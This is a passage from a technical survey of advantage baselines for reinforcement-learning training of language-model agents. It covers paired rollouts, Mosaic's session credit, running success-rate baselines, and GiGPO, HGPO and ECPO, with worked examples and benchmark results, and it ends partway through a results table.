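Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, gives a way to measure the problem. Call the full set of random draws that the environment makes for one rollout its schedule, $\omega$. The schedule determines which tool calls fail, which reads return old data and whether the grader errs. Once the schedule is fixed, only the model's own sampling is still random. The variance of the reward on a task then splits into two parts:

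$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\omega]\big)}_{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid\omega)\big]}_{\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}.$$

The ratio $\lambda$ is the luck share (it has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ in GAE).

Suppose a tool is down on half of all schedules, and an outage cuts the agent's success rate from 0.8 to 0.2. The average success rate is 0.5, and each kind of schedule differs from it by 0.3, so $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}=0.3^2=0.09$. With the schedule fixed, the variance of a 0/1 reward is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ in both cases. The total variance is therefore $0.09+0.16=0.25$, and the luck share is $0.09/0.25=0.36$.

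The remaining 64% reflects randomness in the environment as well as skill. If a call fails and some rollouts retry while others give up, the difference in their rewards counts toward $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$, although it would not have arisen without the fault.

### Paired rollouts

A trainer that controls the environment's randomness can draw a new schedule for each group and replay it for all eight rollouts. Sakib calls these paired rollouts, and they apply an old simulation technique, common random numbers, to group baselines. Sharing a schedule within a group doesn't change the distribution of schedules that each rollout faces.

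Replaying a schedule takes care because the third tool call in one rollout may look up a customer while the third in another cancels an order. Sakib therefore attaches each random draw to an event, defined by the tool, the record it acts on, and how many times the agent has already made that call. Two rollouts that both try to cancel order 12 for the first time get the same draw, whatever they did earlier. The call may still return different results in each, because an earlier write or an active rate limit can affect it.

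Pairing cancels the randomness that two rollouts share. This reduces the variance of the difference between their rewards from $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$ to $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$, which multiplies it by $1-\lambda$. In the outage example, the variance falls from 0.50 to 0.32, so unpaired comparisons would need 1.56 times as many repetitions to be equally precise.

Pairing makes estimates of the agent's overall success rate less precise. Eight independent rollouts sample eight schedules, and their mean has variance $0.25/8=0.031$. Eight paired rollouts share one schedule, and their mean has variance $0.09+0.16/8=0.11$, which is about what 2.3 independent rollouts would give.

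However, the paired mean estimates a better baseline value, because the agent should expect 0.2 during an outage and 0.5 is too high. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea for critics. It proves that a baseline can depend on the environment's entire future sequence of random inputs without biasing the gradient, as long as the agent's actions do not influence that sequence. The trainer can look up these inputs after the rollout, even though the agent could not see them in advance.

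In their example, a program assigns incoming jobs to one of two servers. A burst of large jobs lengthens both queues whatever the program decides, so good decisions made before a burst look bad under an ordinary value function. A baseline fitted to each job sequence cut gradient variance 50-fold and raised the test reward by 33%. The mean of a paired group is a cruder baseline because it accounts for the schedule but not for the state the rollout has reached.

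Sharing a schedule makes the rewards in a group depend on each other, but Sakib shows that the unbiasedness proof still holds because the baseline's contribution averages to zero under every fixed schedule. With division by the standard deviation, however, sharing a schedule can change the expected update because it changes the distribution of the divisor.

### When pairing makes the gradient noisier

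Pairing rollouts on the same schedule removes environmental luck from each advantage, but it does not guarantee a less noisy gradient, because the whole group then learns from only one schedule. If that schedule makes the task impossible, all eight rollouts fail and provide no learning signal.

The trade-off can be written down approximately. Let $V_\omega$ be the success rate under schedule $\omega$, $V$ the overall success rate, and $\psi$ again the summed gradient of a rollout's log-probabilities. If the baseline is accurate and the squared length of $\psi$ is unrelated to the reward, the variance with pairing minus the variance without it is about

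$$\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\operatorname{Var}_\omega(\nabla V_\omega)-\frac1G\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\omega-V)^2\lVert\psi\rVert^2\big].$$

The first term measures the harm from using one schedule instead of $G$, and it is large when different schedules require different updates. The second measures the benefit of removing luck from the advantages.

Sakib derives an exact condition for one kind of noise, a grader that marks a true success as a failure with probability $q$ and never makes the opposite mistake. Let $r_i$ be the true reward, $g_c$ the group's gradient computed from true rewards, and $\bar\psi$ the group's average $\psi$. Pairing reduces the variance exactly when

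$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g_c\rVert^2<\frac{1}{G^2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i r_i\lVert\psi_i-\bar\psi\rVert^2.$$

The right side measures how widely the successful rollouts' $\psi_i$ scatter around the group's average.

The condition fails in this example with two actions. One always succeeds and should earn 1, and the other always fails and earns 0. The policy picks them equally often, and the grader mistakenly scores 10% of successes as 0. For groups of eight, pairing lowers the variance of reward differences by 9%, from 0.495 to 0.450, but raises the variance of the gradient from 0.0026 to 0.0058. All successful rollouts took the same action, so their $\psi_i$ are identical and add up to a strong gradient. Independent grading errors weaken that gradient slightly in many groups, while a shared error removes it entirely in one group out of ten.

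Language-model rollouts are probably closer to the opposite extreme. Two successful attempts consist of different text, and in a model with millions of trainable weights their $\psi_i$ may be nearly orthogonal. If all the $\psi_i$ are orthogonal and equally long, pairing lowers the variance for every group with at least two true successes and leaves it unchanged for other groups.

### What pairing did for a 2-billion-parameter agent

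Sakib tested this with Qwen3.5-2B in a simulated back office. The agent has thirteen tools for handling customers, orders, stock and support tickets, and a program grades it by comparing the final records with the correct ones. In one condition, each eligible tool call fails with probability 0.25, through errors, rate limits, outages, old data or truncated lists. In another, the tools work, but the grader rejects 10% of correct results. Each condition had three training runs with pairing and three without, and two more runs had no noise. Every run used 24 tasks with eight rollouts each for 100 steps.

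To measure the luck share, Sakib ran 16 tasks under eight schedules, with eight rollouts per schedule. Under tool faults, the luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 after. These numbers depend heavily on the simulator's design. An early version, which tied faults to a call's position in the episode and had other defects, gave a luck share of only 0.03. Sakib then chose faults that would produce an appreciable share.

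When the grader was unreliable, pairing eliminated false differences in advantage between correct rollouts. If the grader wrongly rejects one rollout in a group of eight correct ones, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35 each. Such differences appeared in 55.8% of all-correct groups without pairing and in none with it.

Under tool faults, pairing also left more groups contributing no gradient because their rewards were identical. This happened in 52% to 54% of paired groups, compared with about 13% of independent ones.

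The gradient still became less noisy overall. Sakib froze the model at eight points from two of the paired runs and measured the gradient's variance with and without pairing. With mean-centered advantages, pairing lowered the variance by 21% to 30% for grading errors and by 40% to 63% for tool faults. With GRPO's standard deviation and the trainer's importance weights included, pairing lowered the variance in 15 of 16 measurements. None of these measurements has an error estimate.

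The evidence for better learning is weaker. Under tool faults, the paired runs ended with an average success rate of 66.8%, against 61.8% for the independent runs, and were ahead by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points in the three pairs. But Sakib's main criterion, fixed before 13 of the 14 runs, used the success rate averaged over all of training, which had to be higher in every pair and at least 0.03 higher on average across pairs. The average gain was 0.037, but one pair fell by 0.002, so the result did not meet the criterion. For grading errors, the gain was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to +0.033. Repeating one of those runs on different hardware changed its score by 0.05.

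In the pair of runs that showed no gain under tool faults, Sakib measured the gradient at six points of the paired run, and pairing lowered the variance at every one. The less noisy gradient evidently did not speed up learning there, and three pairs of runs on one small model are too few to show how often it does. Pairing still takes little extra work where a simulator already exposes its random draws, but the trainer cannot replay those draws on a live website.

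### Groups with no common start

The same variance split applies if $\omega$ is the starting state. In the earlier Sokoban example, with success rates of 90% and 10%, differences in board difficulty account for 0.16 of the 0.25 reward variance in the group comparison, or 64%. Giving every rollout in a group the same board removes this part, just as pairing removes the part due to the schedule.

de Oliveira and colleagues had no prompt to define a group in their control tasks. They ran eight copies of the environment at once and treated the resulting episodes as a group, although each copy starts from a slightly random position. As described earlier, PPO with a critic beat this version of GRPO on every task except pole balancing. They also varied the group size from 8 to as many as 128 episodes, and groups of eight generally did best. Smaller groups allow more updates from the same amount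 of experience, but the advantage largely remained when they compared runs after equal numbers of training iterations.

They suggest that larger groups mix more unrelated episodes. This explanation seems incomplete. Every episode starts from the same random distribution, so a group of 64 is no more varied on average than a group of eight, and its mean is more precise. The starting positions in these tasks also differ only slightly. Most of the gap to PPO therefore probably arises later in the episode, where the critic can assign different values to good and bad states, while the group mean is the same for both.

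The result for the simulated cheetah supports this. The cheetah task was the only one in which episodes never end early, and no critic-free method learned it without discounting. In the other tasks, an episode ends early when the agent fails by falling over or succeeds by reaching its goal, which separates good episodes from bad ones even when a single number scores the whole episode. GRPO did best on the cheetah with a discount of about 0.9, which bases each action's credit mostly on rewards from the next ten or so steps.

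### One attempt with several prefixes

Even when all rollouts begin with the same prompt, an agent may not keep that prompt and its history in front of it. When the context window fills up, many agents write a summary, discard the history and continue from the summary, which is context compaction. An agent may also hand part of the task to a sub-agent that starts with a fresh context. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, call each stretch with one continuous context a session. For the training software, every session is a separate sample with its own prefix, and two attempts at one task can produce different numbers of them. (KAT-Coder, a coding agent covered in the section on critics and group baselines, also has split sessions.)

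The usual solution is broadcasting, where the trainer computes one advantage per attempt and gives it to every session, including the ones that wrote the summaries. This is as valid as giving one advantage to every turn, as long as each attempt counts once in the group mean. If the trainer counted each session separately instead, a successful attempt with one session and a failed attempt with seven would have a mean reward of 0.125 instead of 0.5. The baseline for each failed session would also depend on the action being evaluated, because it would include the other six failed sessions, which share the same reward.

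Broadcasting cannot distinguish a useful session from a wasted one. Mosaic makes two changes. The first adjusts each attempt's advantage by how many sessions it used:

$$\hat A_i'=(1-\rho u_i)\,\hat A_i,\qquad \rho=0.2.$$

Here $u_i$ is the attempt's rank by number of sessions among attempts with the same outcome, scaled from −1 for the fewest to +1 for the most. If the three successes in the earlier group of eight used one, two and four sessions, their common advantage of 1.291 becomes 1.549, 1.291 and 1.033. Among failures, attempts that used more sessions get a smaller penalty, on the theory that an early failure may have explored too little. Groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed get a small signal from session counts alone. Because the number of sessions depends on the agent's actions, this adjustment changes the objective, unlike a baseline. It deliberately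 favors short successes over long ones.

The second change gives credit to individual sessions without needing two sessions with the same prefix. The trainer measures the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the correct answer before and after a session, and takes the difference as the session's gain. It then standardizes the gains within each task, separately for ordinary, compaction and sub-agent sessions, and adds a tenth of the result to the advantage. Compaction gathers no new evidence and has a lower average gain, so standardizing all sessions together would routinely penalize compaction sessions for their type. The final session gets no such credit because it usually contains the answer.

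Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 search tasks and tested it on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

| Training method | Accuracy with compaction | Sessions per attempt | Accuracy with sub-agents | Sessions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 1.70 | 21.6% | 2.98 |
| GRPO, one session per attempt | 34.7% | 1.24 | 31.9% | 2.09 |
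| Broadcasting | 35.3% | 3.17 | 31.4% | 4.43 |
| Mosaic | 38.9% | 2.35 | 32.5% | 3.77 |

Training on split attempts with broadcasting hardly improved on ordinary GRPO in either setting. Mosaic gained another 3.6 points with compaction but only 1.0 with sub-agents. With 1,266 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, not counting variation between training runs, so the sub-agent result could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that a sub-agent's report can affect several later sessions, which its immediate gain does not capture.

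### Averaging over the whole batch

Some baselines need no group of rollouts from one start. The simplest is the average reward of everything in the training batch. *REINFORCE++* (2025) takes one response per prompt and standardizes the advantages across the batch. This is about as unbiased as a group mean, but it treats all tasks as equally difficult. With equal numbers of tasks at 90% and 10% success, it produces these advantages before division by the standard deviation:

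| Outcome | Batch mean (0.5) as baseline | Task's own success rate as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy task | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Failure on an easy task | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Success on a hard task | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Failure on a hard task | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The average squared advantage is 0.25 when the baseline is the batch mean and 0.09 when it is the task's own success rate. A batch mean works well only if success rates vary much less between tasks than outcomes vary within each task.

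*REINFORCE++* also has a version for harder tasks that samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the group mean, and then standardizes over the batch. Subtracting the group mean accounts for differences in difficulty, so the only remaining assumption is that one scale suits every task. Using the same divisor for the whole batch also avoids the extra weight that GRPO's per-group division gives to tasks with very high or very low success rates.

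*COPO* (2025) compares whole groups to get a signal when every response in a group earns the same reward. It gives each response to a prompt the group's average reward minus a constant, and correctly argues that using the same constant for every prompt leaves the direction of the expected gradient unchanged. However, in a group of $G$ responses, a response's own reward makes up only $1/G$ of the average. The expected gradient shrinks by the same factor, and the other rewards in the average add only noise.

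### Remembering each task's success rate

A trainer that returns to the same tasks can store a running success rate for each. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep two numbers per task, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures, and estimate the success rate as $\hat v=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After a new reward $r$ of 0 or 1, they update

$$\alpha\leftarrow\rho\,\alpha+r,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\rho\,\beta+(1-r),\qquad \rho=2^{-D/D_{\text{half}}}.$$

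$D$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that last attempted the task, so old results lose weight faster when the policy has changed more. With $\alpha=4$, $\beta=6$ and $\rho=0.9$, a success gets an advantage of $1-0.4=0.6$, and the estimate then rises to 0.46. Computing the advantage before the update keeps the baseline independent of the new rollout.

This method works however much tasks differ in difficulty, but it assumes that each task's difficulty changes slowly between visits. If the true success rate has risen from 0.4 to 0.7 since the last attempt, the outdated baseline adds 0.09 to a reward variance of 0.21. The task must also recur with the same starting state. Mosaic's training made only one pass through its 1,000 tasks, so a running average would have had no history unless the trainer collected some first, as Xu and Ding do. A running average also can't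 remove the luck of a particular schedule, because each earlier attempt had a different schedule.

The practical advantage of Xu and Ding's method is that no rollout has to wait for the rest of its group. Agent rollouts vary greatly in length, and in a simulation of such workloads, Xu and Ding calculated a 4.35-fold increase in training throughput. For the actual training, they used Qwen3-8B on math problems with a Python interpreter. Majority-vote accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, was 3.4 points higher than with GRPO. Their method also samples tasks of intermediate difficulty more often, but they attribute the accuracy gain to the baseline and the batch-wide standardization. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) uses the same tracker in a training stage that keeps only one segment per problem, so there is no group to average.

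*Tracking the Moving Frontier* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents. Its Long-Short Term Advantage Estimator (LSTAE) runs one rollout per task and subtracts a similar running success rate, which already includes the new reward. Including that reward only shrinks the advantage by a factor that does not depend on the reward, so the expected direction for each task stays the same. LSTAE also stores recent rollouts of each task, looks for states that recur in them, and adds a second credit based on the average return from each such state.

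They standardize both credits over the batch and prove that, apart from a constant scale factor, the error this introduces disappears as the batch grows. The proof assumes that every task and turn has the same true baseline. That is a reasonable approximation for the first credit, because LSTAE has already subtracted the task's success rate from it. It is harder to defend for the second, which averages easy and hard tasks together without that correction.

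Yao and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 128 rollouts per training step, averaging three runs. The group methods used 16 tasks with eight rollouts each, and the others used 128 tasks with one each.

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% ± 3.6 | 56.8% ± 3.8 |
| Running average (Xu and Ding) | 68.8% ± 1.6 | 63.2% ± 2.7 |
| Group mean plus anchor states (Feng and colleagues) | 86.7% ± 1.7 | 65.0% ± 3.2 |
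| LSTAE | 87.1% ± 2.1 | 67.9% ± 2.4 |

A running average did somewhat worse than GRPO on ALFWorld and better on WebShop, so it can apparently replace a same-start group without a consistent loss. The two methods that also use recurring states made the large gains on ALFWorld. It is less clear why recurring states helped in LSTAE. According to its formula, the second credit is the average return from a state, compared with the rest of the batch. If the state occurred nine times before, the current action's return makes up only a tenth of that average, so the credit mostly reflects how good the state was rather than how good the action was.

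## Can states that recur across rollouts serve as new starting points?

An agent's rollouts diverge after the first turn, but they often reach the same state later, such as a results page that two attempts both open. These shared states are called anchor states. A trainer can compare only the turns taken at an anchor state and use their average return to estimate that state's value. An average over whole rollouts does not estimate this value.

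### Grouping turns by state

Feng and colleagues built a training method on this idea in May 2025 and called it Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO). The agent collects its rollouts exactly as in GRPO. Once they finish, the trainer does the following:

1. It uses the state at each turn as a key in a hash table, which gathers all turns at the same anchor state into one step-level group.
2. It computes the discounted return $G_t$ from each turn onward.
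3. Within each step-level group, it subtracts the mean return from each turn's return, and may also divide by the standard deviation. The result is the step-level advantage $A^S$.
4. It adds this to the rollout-level advantage $A^E$ that GRPO would use, so the total is $A^E+\omega A^S$, with $\omega=1$ in all the experiments.

A state that occurs only once forms a group of one, and $A^S$ is then zero.

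Suppose two rollouts reach the same results page. One visits it at turn 2, clicks on the wrong shoes, comes back at turn 4, clicks on the right ones and buys them at turn 6 for a reward of 1. The other visits the page once, goes to the next page of results and never finds the shoes. With $\gamma=0.95$, the three turns get these advantages:

| Action at the page | Return | Return minus mean (0.572) | Divided by standard deviation (0.406) |
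|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shoes, turn 2 | $0.95^4=0.815$ | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| Right shoes, turn 4 | $0.95^2=0.903$ | +0.33 | +0.81 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.57 | −1.41 |

GRPO would give both clicks in the successful rollout the same credit. GiGPO ranks the click on the right shoes above the click on the wrong ones, but only because of the discount, since both clicks would have a return of 1 at $\gamma=1$. The wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

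### How much of the mismatch this removes

Adding $A^S$ to $A^E$ does not replace the group baseline with the state's own value. It lands halfway between them. Take the bad state from the earlier two-turn example, where the agent succeeds 10% of the time and the group mean is 0.5. With large groups, no discount and no division by the standard deviation, an action with reward $R$ gets

$$(R-0.5)+(R-0.1)=2\,(R-0.3).$$

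This is the ordinary update at twice the size, with a baseline of 0.3. The better action, *a*, therefore still gets negative credit on average (−0.2, against −0.6 for *b*). But the gradient is less noisy. By the same calculation as before, the trainer needs 12 visits to the bad state, compared with 24 using the group baseline and 8 using the state's own value. A larger $\omega$ would move the baseline closer to the state's value, but Feng and colleagues left it at 1 without tuning it.

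### Several visits by one rollout

The average return of *other* rollouts at a state is a valid baseline, just as the leave-one-out mean is. But GiGPO's groups also include the same rollout's other visits to the state, and the returns from those visits can depend on the action being evaluated. In the shopping example, the baseline for the click at turn 2 includes the return from turn 4, when the agent was back on that page because of what it clicked at turn 2. The baseline for the click at turn 4 likewise includes the return from turn 2, which contains the reward that the click at turn 4 helped to earn.

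This changes the expected gradient, whereas the mismatch above only adds noise. Leaving out every visit by the rollout being evaluated would fix it. The only remaining visit has a return of 0, so the wrong click would get +0.815 and the right click +0.903.

Loops also distort the mean, because GiGPO averages over visits rather than rollouts. If the failed rollout had visited the page eight times instead of once, the group would contain eight zeros and the mean would fall from 0.572 to 0.172. The wrong click in the successful rollout would then get +0.64 instead of +0.24, even though the click was the same.

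Groups that include repeated visits from one rollout are common early in training. With eight rollouts per task, any group of more than eight visits must be of this kind. In an ALFWorld run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Feng and colleagues found that 16.2% of step-level groups had 10 to 49 members at iteration 10, and 5.6% had 50 or more. By iteration 75 these shares had dropped to 12.1% and 3.1%, and by iteration 140 most groups had six to eight members. They took this final group size as a sign that all eight rollouts were following much the same path. If so, groups were easy to form by then, but there was less to compare within them.

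Groups with a single member stayed below 35% of all groups throughout. The share of turns without a match is much smaller, because one large group can hold dozens of turns.

### What GiGPO gained

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models for 150 iterations. Each iteration used 16 tasks, with eight rollouts per task. A success earned 10 points, and an invalid command subtracted 0.1. The table gives averages over three seeds. The WebShop score is the average partial credit, scaled to 100.

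| Model | Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | PPO with critic | 54.4% ± 3.1 | 73.8 ± 3.0 | 51.5% ± 2.9 |
| 1.5B | RLOO | 69.7% ± 2.5 | 73.9 ± 5.6 | 52.1% ± 6.7 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 72.8% ± 3.6 | 75.8 ± 3.5 | 56.8% ± 3.8 |
| 1.5B | GiGPO | 86.7% ± 1.7 | 83.1 ± 1.6 | 65.0% ± 3.2 |
| 1.5B | GiGPO, no standard deviation | 86.1% ± 4.7 | 83.5 ± 1.8 | 67.4% ± 4.5 |
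| 7B | PPO with critic | 80.4% ± 2.7 | 81.4 ± 3.1 | 68.7% ± 5.1 |
| 7B | RLOO | 75.5% ± 4.6 | 80.3 ± 3.2 | 65.7% ± 4.0 |
| 7B | GRPO | 77.6% ± 5.2 | 79.3 ± 2.8 | 66.1% ± 3.7 |
| 7B | GiGPO | 90.8% ± 1.3 | 84.4 ± 2.9 | 72.8% ± 3.2 |
| 7B | GiGPO, no standard deviation | 90.2% ± 2.3 | 86.2 ± 2.6 | 75.2% ± 3.8 |

The gain over GRPO on ALFWorld is about 13 points for both model sizes, much larger than the variation between seeds. On WebShop, the gain is 7 to 11 points and less certain. Within ALFWorld, the smaller model improved most on tasks that involve long searches. Its success rate at finding two objects and putting both away rose from 53.5% to 76.4%, while its success rate on the simplest task, moving one object, rose from 85.3% to 94.4%.

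Other changes to GRPO can improve results as much as adding step-level groups. On WebShop with the smaller model, GRPO with only DAPO's clipping limits and filtering of uniform groups reached 66.1%, about the same as GiGPO. Combining DAPO's changes with GiGPO gave 75.0%, so the gains largely add up.

Feng and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on small Sokoban boards. Its success rate rose from 67.1% with GRPO to 76.9% with GiGPO, and to 81.0% when GiGPO did not divide advantages by their standard deviation. Sokoban suits state matching because the picture of the board shows the environment's complete state, so the best move is the same whenever two pictures are identical.

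The extra computation is negligible. Hashing takes 0.01 seconds per iteration and computing the advantages takes 0.53 seconds, which adds roughly 0.15% to the about 363 seconds that everything else takes. The paper reports "< 0.002%", probably because the fraction 0.0015 was printed as if it were a percentage.

In an ablation on the smaller model, removing either $A^E$ or $A^S$ lowered success markedly. Without $A^E$, success fell on every task, which Feng and colleagues attribute to losing a stable signal about the whole rollout. Later experiments, described below, contradict this.

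### When are two states alike enough?

An exact match between observations can hide a difference in state, as in one rollout that Feng and colleagues print in full. An ALFWorld agent has to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. At turn 4 it is at countertop 1, sees no egg, and goes to countertop 2, where it finds three eggs. At turn 10 it is back at countertop 1 with a heated egg and puts it down, which completes the task. The two observations at countertop 1 are identical because the text lists what is on the countertop but not what the agent is carrying.

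If the trainer matches on this text alone, and no other rollout visits the countertop, the two turns form a group of two. Their returns are $0.95^6=0.735$ and 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a step-level advantage of −1 to the move that led the agent to the egg and +1 to the later turn. Adding the list of available commands to the key would separate the two turns, because only the later list includes putting down the egg.

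Two turns at the same anchor state can still have different prompts, because the prompt in these experiments contains the last two observations and commands as well as the task, the turn number and the current observation. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair comparison needs turns that share both the anchor state and this recent history, which they call "Oracle" steps. They found that, during training, the advantages from GRPO and GiGPO both differed from those computed from Oracle groups, GRPO's by much more.

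They describe these differences as bias. But when the visits come from different rollouts, mixing histories adds noise to the gradient without changing its expected direction, just as the group mean does. The Oracle groups are also an unreliable reference because many have only two or three members. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1 however small the difference in returns.

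The earlier example of two agents on one results page illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the agent that has just run its first search succeeds 70% of the time, the agent that has already rejected three products succeeds 30% of the time, and both histories are equally common.

| Baseline for a turn just after the first search | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Mean of seven other turns with either history | 0.076 |
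| Mean of three other turns with the same history | 0.070 |
| One other turn with the same history | 0.210 |

Pooling the histories gives an estimate that differs from the true value of 0.7 by 0.2 on average, but averaging over more turns nearly offsets this error. When only one turn matches exactly, exact matching gives a far worse estimate than loose matching.

### Nested groups

Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization (HGPO), which He and colleagues published in February 2026, uses loose and strict matches together. Every turn belongs to several groups. Group 0 contains all turns with the same current state, as in GiGPO. Group 1 keeps only those whose previous state also matches, and so on up to group $K$, where $K$ is the number of earlier turns in the prompt. The trainer computes an advantage in each group and takes a weighted average:

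$$A^H=\sum_{k=0}^{K}w_kA_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{(k+1)^\alpha}{\sum_j (j+1)^\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the default, and $K=2$, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Suppose a successful turn shares its state with seven others, and four of the eight succeed. Four of the eight, including this turn, also share the previous state, and three of those four succeed. Two of the four, including this turn, share both previous states, and only this turn succeeds. After division by the standard deviation, the turn's advantages in the three groups are +1, +0.58 and +1. Their weighted average is +0.86, with half of the weight on the group that contains only two turns.

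In the countertop example, HGPO would separate the two visits once it compared the states immediately before them, because the agent came from an open fridge the first time and had just heated the egg the second. Even a full match does not guarantee the same prompt, because the prompt also contains past commands and the turn number, which the matching rule does not compare.

Using the 1.5-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues measured how many turns had at least one match at each depth. The first three columns come from runs with $K=2$ and the last two from runs with $K=4$.

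| Earlier states that must also match | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 97% | 75% | 52% | 34% | 19% |
| WebShop | 92% | 64% | 44% | 21% | 9% |

Nearly every turn in these two environments recurs if only the current state has to match, but few recur if four turns of history must match too. The figures for longer histories somewhat overstate recurrence, because a turn near the start of a rollout has little history to match.

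HGPO gives the variance of the combined estimate as $\sum_k w_k^2v_k$, where $v_k$ is the variance of the advantage in group $k$. This assumes that the groups' errors are uncorrelated, but the groups are nested and all contain the turn under evaluation, so their errors must be strongly correlated. If the three variances are equal and $K=2$, the formula puts the combined variance 61% below that of a single group. With a correlation of 0.8 between groups, the reduction is only 12%. The claim that the combination is no noisier than the smallest group still holds, because it doesn't depend on the errors being uncorrelated.

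### How much the history helps

He and colleagues reran GiGPO with the same software and settings as HGPO. The out-of-distribution column covers ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training.

| Model | $K$ | Method | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, out of distribution | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 2 | GiGPO | 90.2% | 84.8% | 66.5% |
| 1.5B | 2 | HGPO | 92.8% | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.5B | 4 | GiGPO | 93.3% | 91.5% | 73.2% |
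| 1.5B | 4 | HGPO | 94.9% | 92.1% | 78.1% |
| 7B | 2 | GiGPO | 93.3% | 92.2% | 77.6% |
| 7B | 2 | HGPO | 95.4% | 92.1% | 78.5% |
| 7B | 4 | GiGPO | 95.6% | 95.2% | 77.8% |
| 7B | 4 | HGPO | 96.0% | 94.9% | 79.3% |

HGPO helps the smaller model by 0.6 to 5.4 points and the larger one hardly at all. He et al. suggest that the larger model wastes fewer turns, so its histories diverge less. Giving the smaller model a longer memory helps about as much as HGPO does. GiGPO with $K=4$ beats HGPO with $K=2$ in all three columns.

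The three seeds behind these averages change only the testing, so the averages do not show how much the results of a second training run would differ. Changes elsewhere in the system can matter more than the grouping. GiGPO with $K=4$ reached 93.3% on ALFWorld, but only 85.2% with an older version of the same training software.

The ablation results are mixed. Removing the deeper groups lowered the smaller model's results on ALFWorld but slightly raised them on WebShop with $K=2$, from 71.5% to 73.2%. Raising $\alpha$ to 2, which shifts weight toward the strictest matches, lowered success with $K=4$ on both benchmarks. Training on Oracle steps alone failed, which fits the calculation above for very small groups.

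HGPO also leaves out the rollout-level advantage $A^E$. When He and colleagues put it back, results fell in most settings. With only the groups that share a current state, and no $A^E$ or history, the smaller model still reached 90.9% on ALFWorld with $K=2$, about the same as full GiGPO. This conflicts with the ablation by Feng and colleagues, in which dropping $A^E$ caused a large loss. The HGPO result is easier to explain, because all rollouts share the starting state and the step-level group there already compares whole rollouts. At later turns, $A^E$ brings back the offset between the state's value and the group mean. The two studies used different software versions, and neither tested this difference directly.

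### Rare actions and lucky outcomes

Even when states match perfectly, a group may contain only one example of some action. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with an ALFWorld state that eight rollouts visit. Seven take action A, and six of these succeed. One takes action B and also succeeds. If we ignore the discount, GiGPO gives each success +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. Action A's average credit is then slightly negative (−0.05), while B gets +0.38 from a single attempt.

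They use the term "divergent anchors" for states where some actions have many samples and others perhaps only one. They found that the share of these states rose from 9% to 28% over training, as the policy came to prefer one action in each state, and they blame them for the swings in GiGPO's reward late in training. The problem, which they call "divergent anchor bias", is again noise. If B is a poor action, it will fail in most of the groups where it appears, and the large penalties there will outweigh the lucky successes. But a rare action appears in few groups, so this can take a long time.

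Their method, Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO), appeared in June 2026. It averages the returns of all turns that issued the same command at the same state, and pulls each average toward the state's overall mean $\mu$:

$$\tilde\mu_u=\frac{n_u\bar G_u+\kappa\,\mu}{n_u+\kappa},\qquad\kappa=2,$$

where $n_u$ is the number of times the agent took action $u$ there and $\bar G_u$ is its average return. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.875. B's estimate falls from 1 to 0.917, while A's hardly moves, from 0.857 to 0.861. ECPO then subtracts $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation of these estimates across actions.

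A second device lowers the weight of states where the choice of action explains little. The weight is

$$\tanh\!\Big(\frac n2\Big)\,\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of visits, $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between the actions' average returns, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among turns that took the same action. For A and B, it is 0.02. Nearly all of the variation lies between rollouts that took action A, so ECPO should all but ignore this state.

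The published settings undo much of this. Dividing by the standard deviation across actions cancels most of the pull toward the mean, so B's advantage is +1.34 with the pull and +1.40 without it. ECPO also gives no step-level credit to states reached before turn 7, and sets a minimum weight of 0.5 for later states that have at least two visits, two different actions and some variation in returns. If the paper's example occurs after turn 7, ECPO therefore gives B, the rare action, a step-level credit of $0.5\times1.34=+0.67$, more than the +0.38 it gets from GiGPO.

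It nevertheless did better in training. With groups of eight, these were the success rates:

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GiGPO | 87.5% ± 0.6 | 64.6% ± 3.1 |
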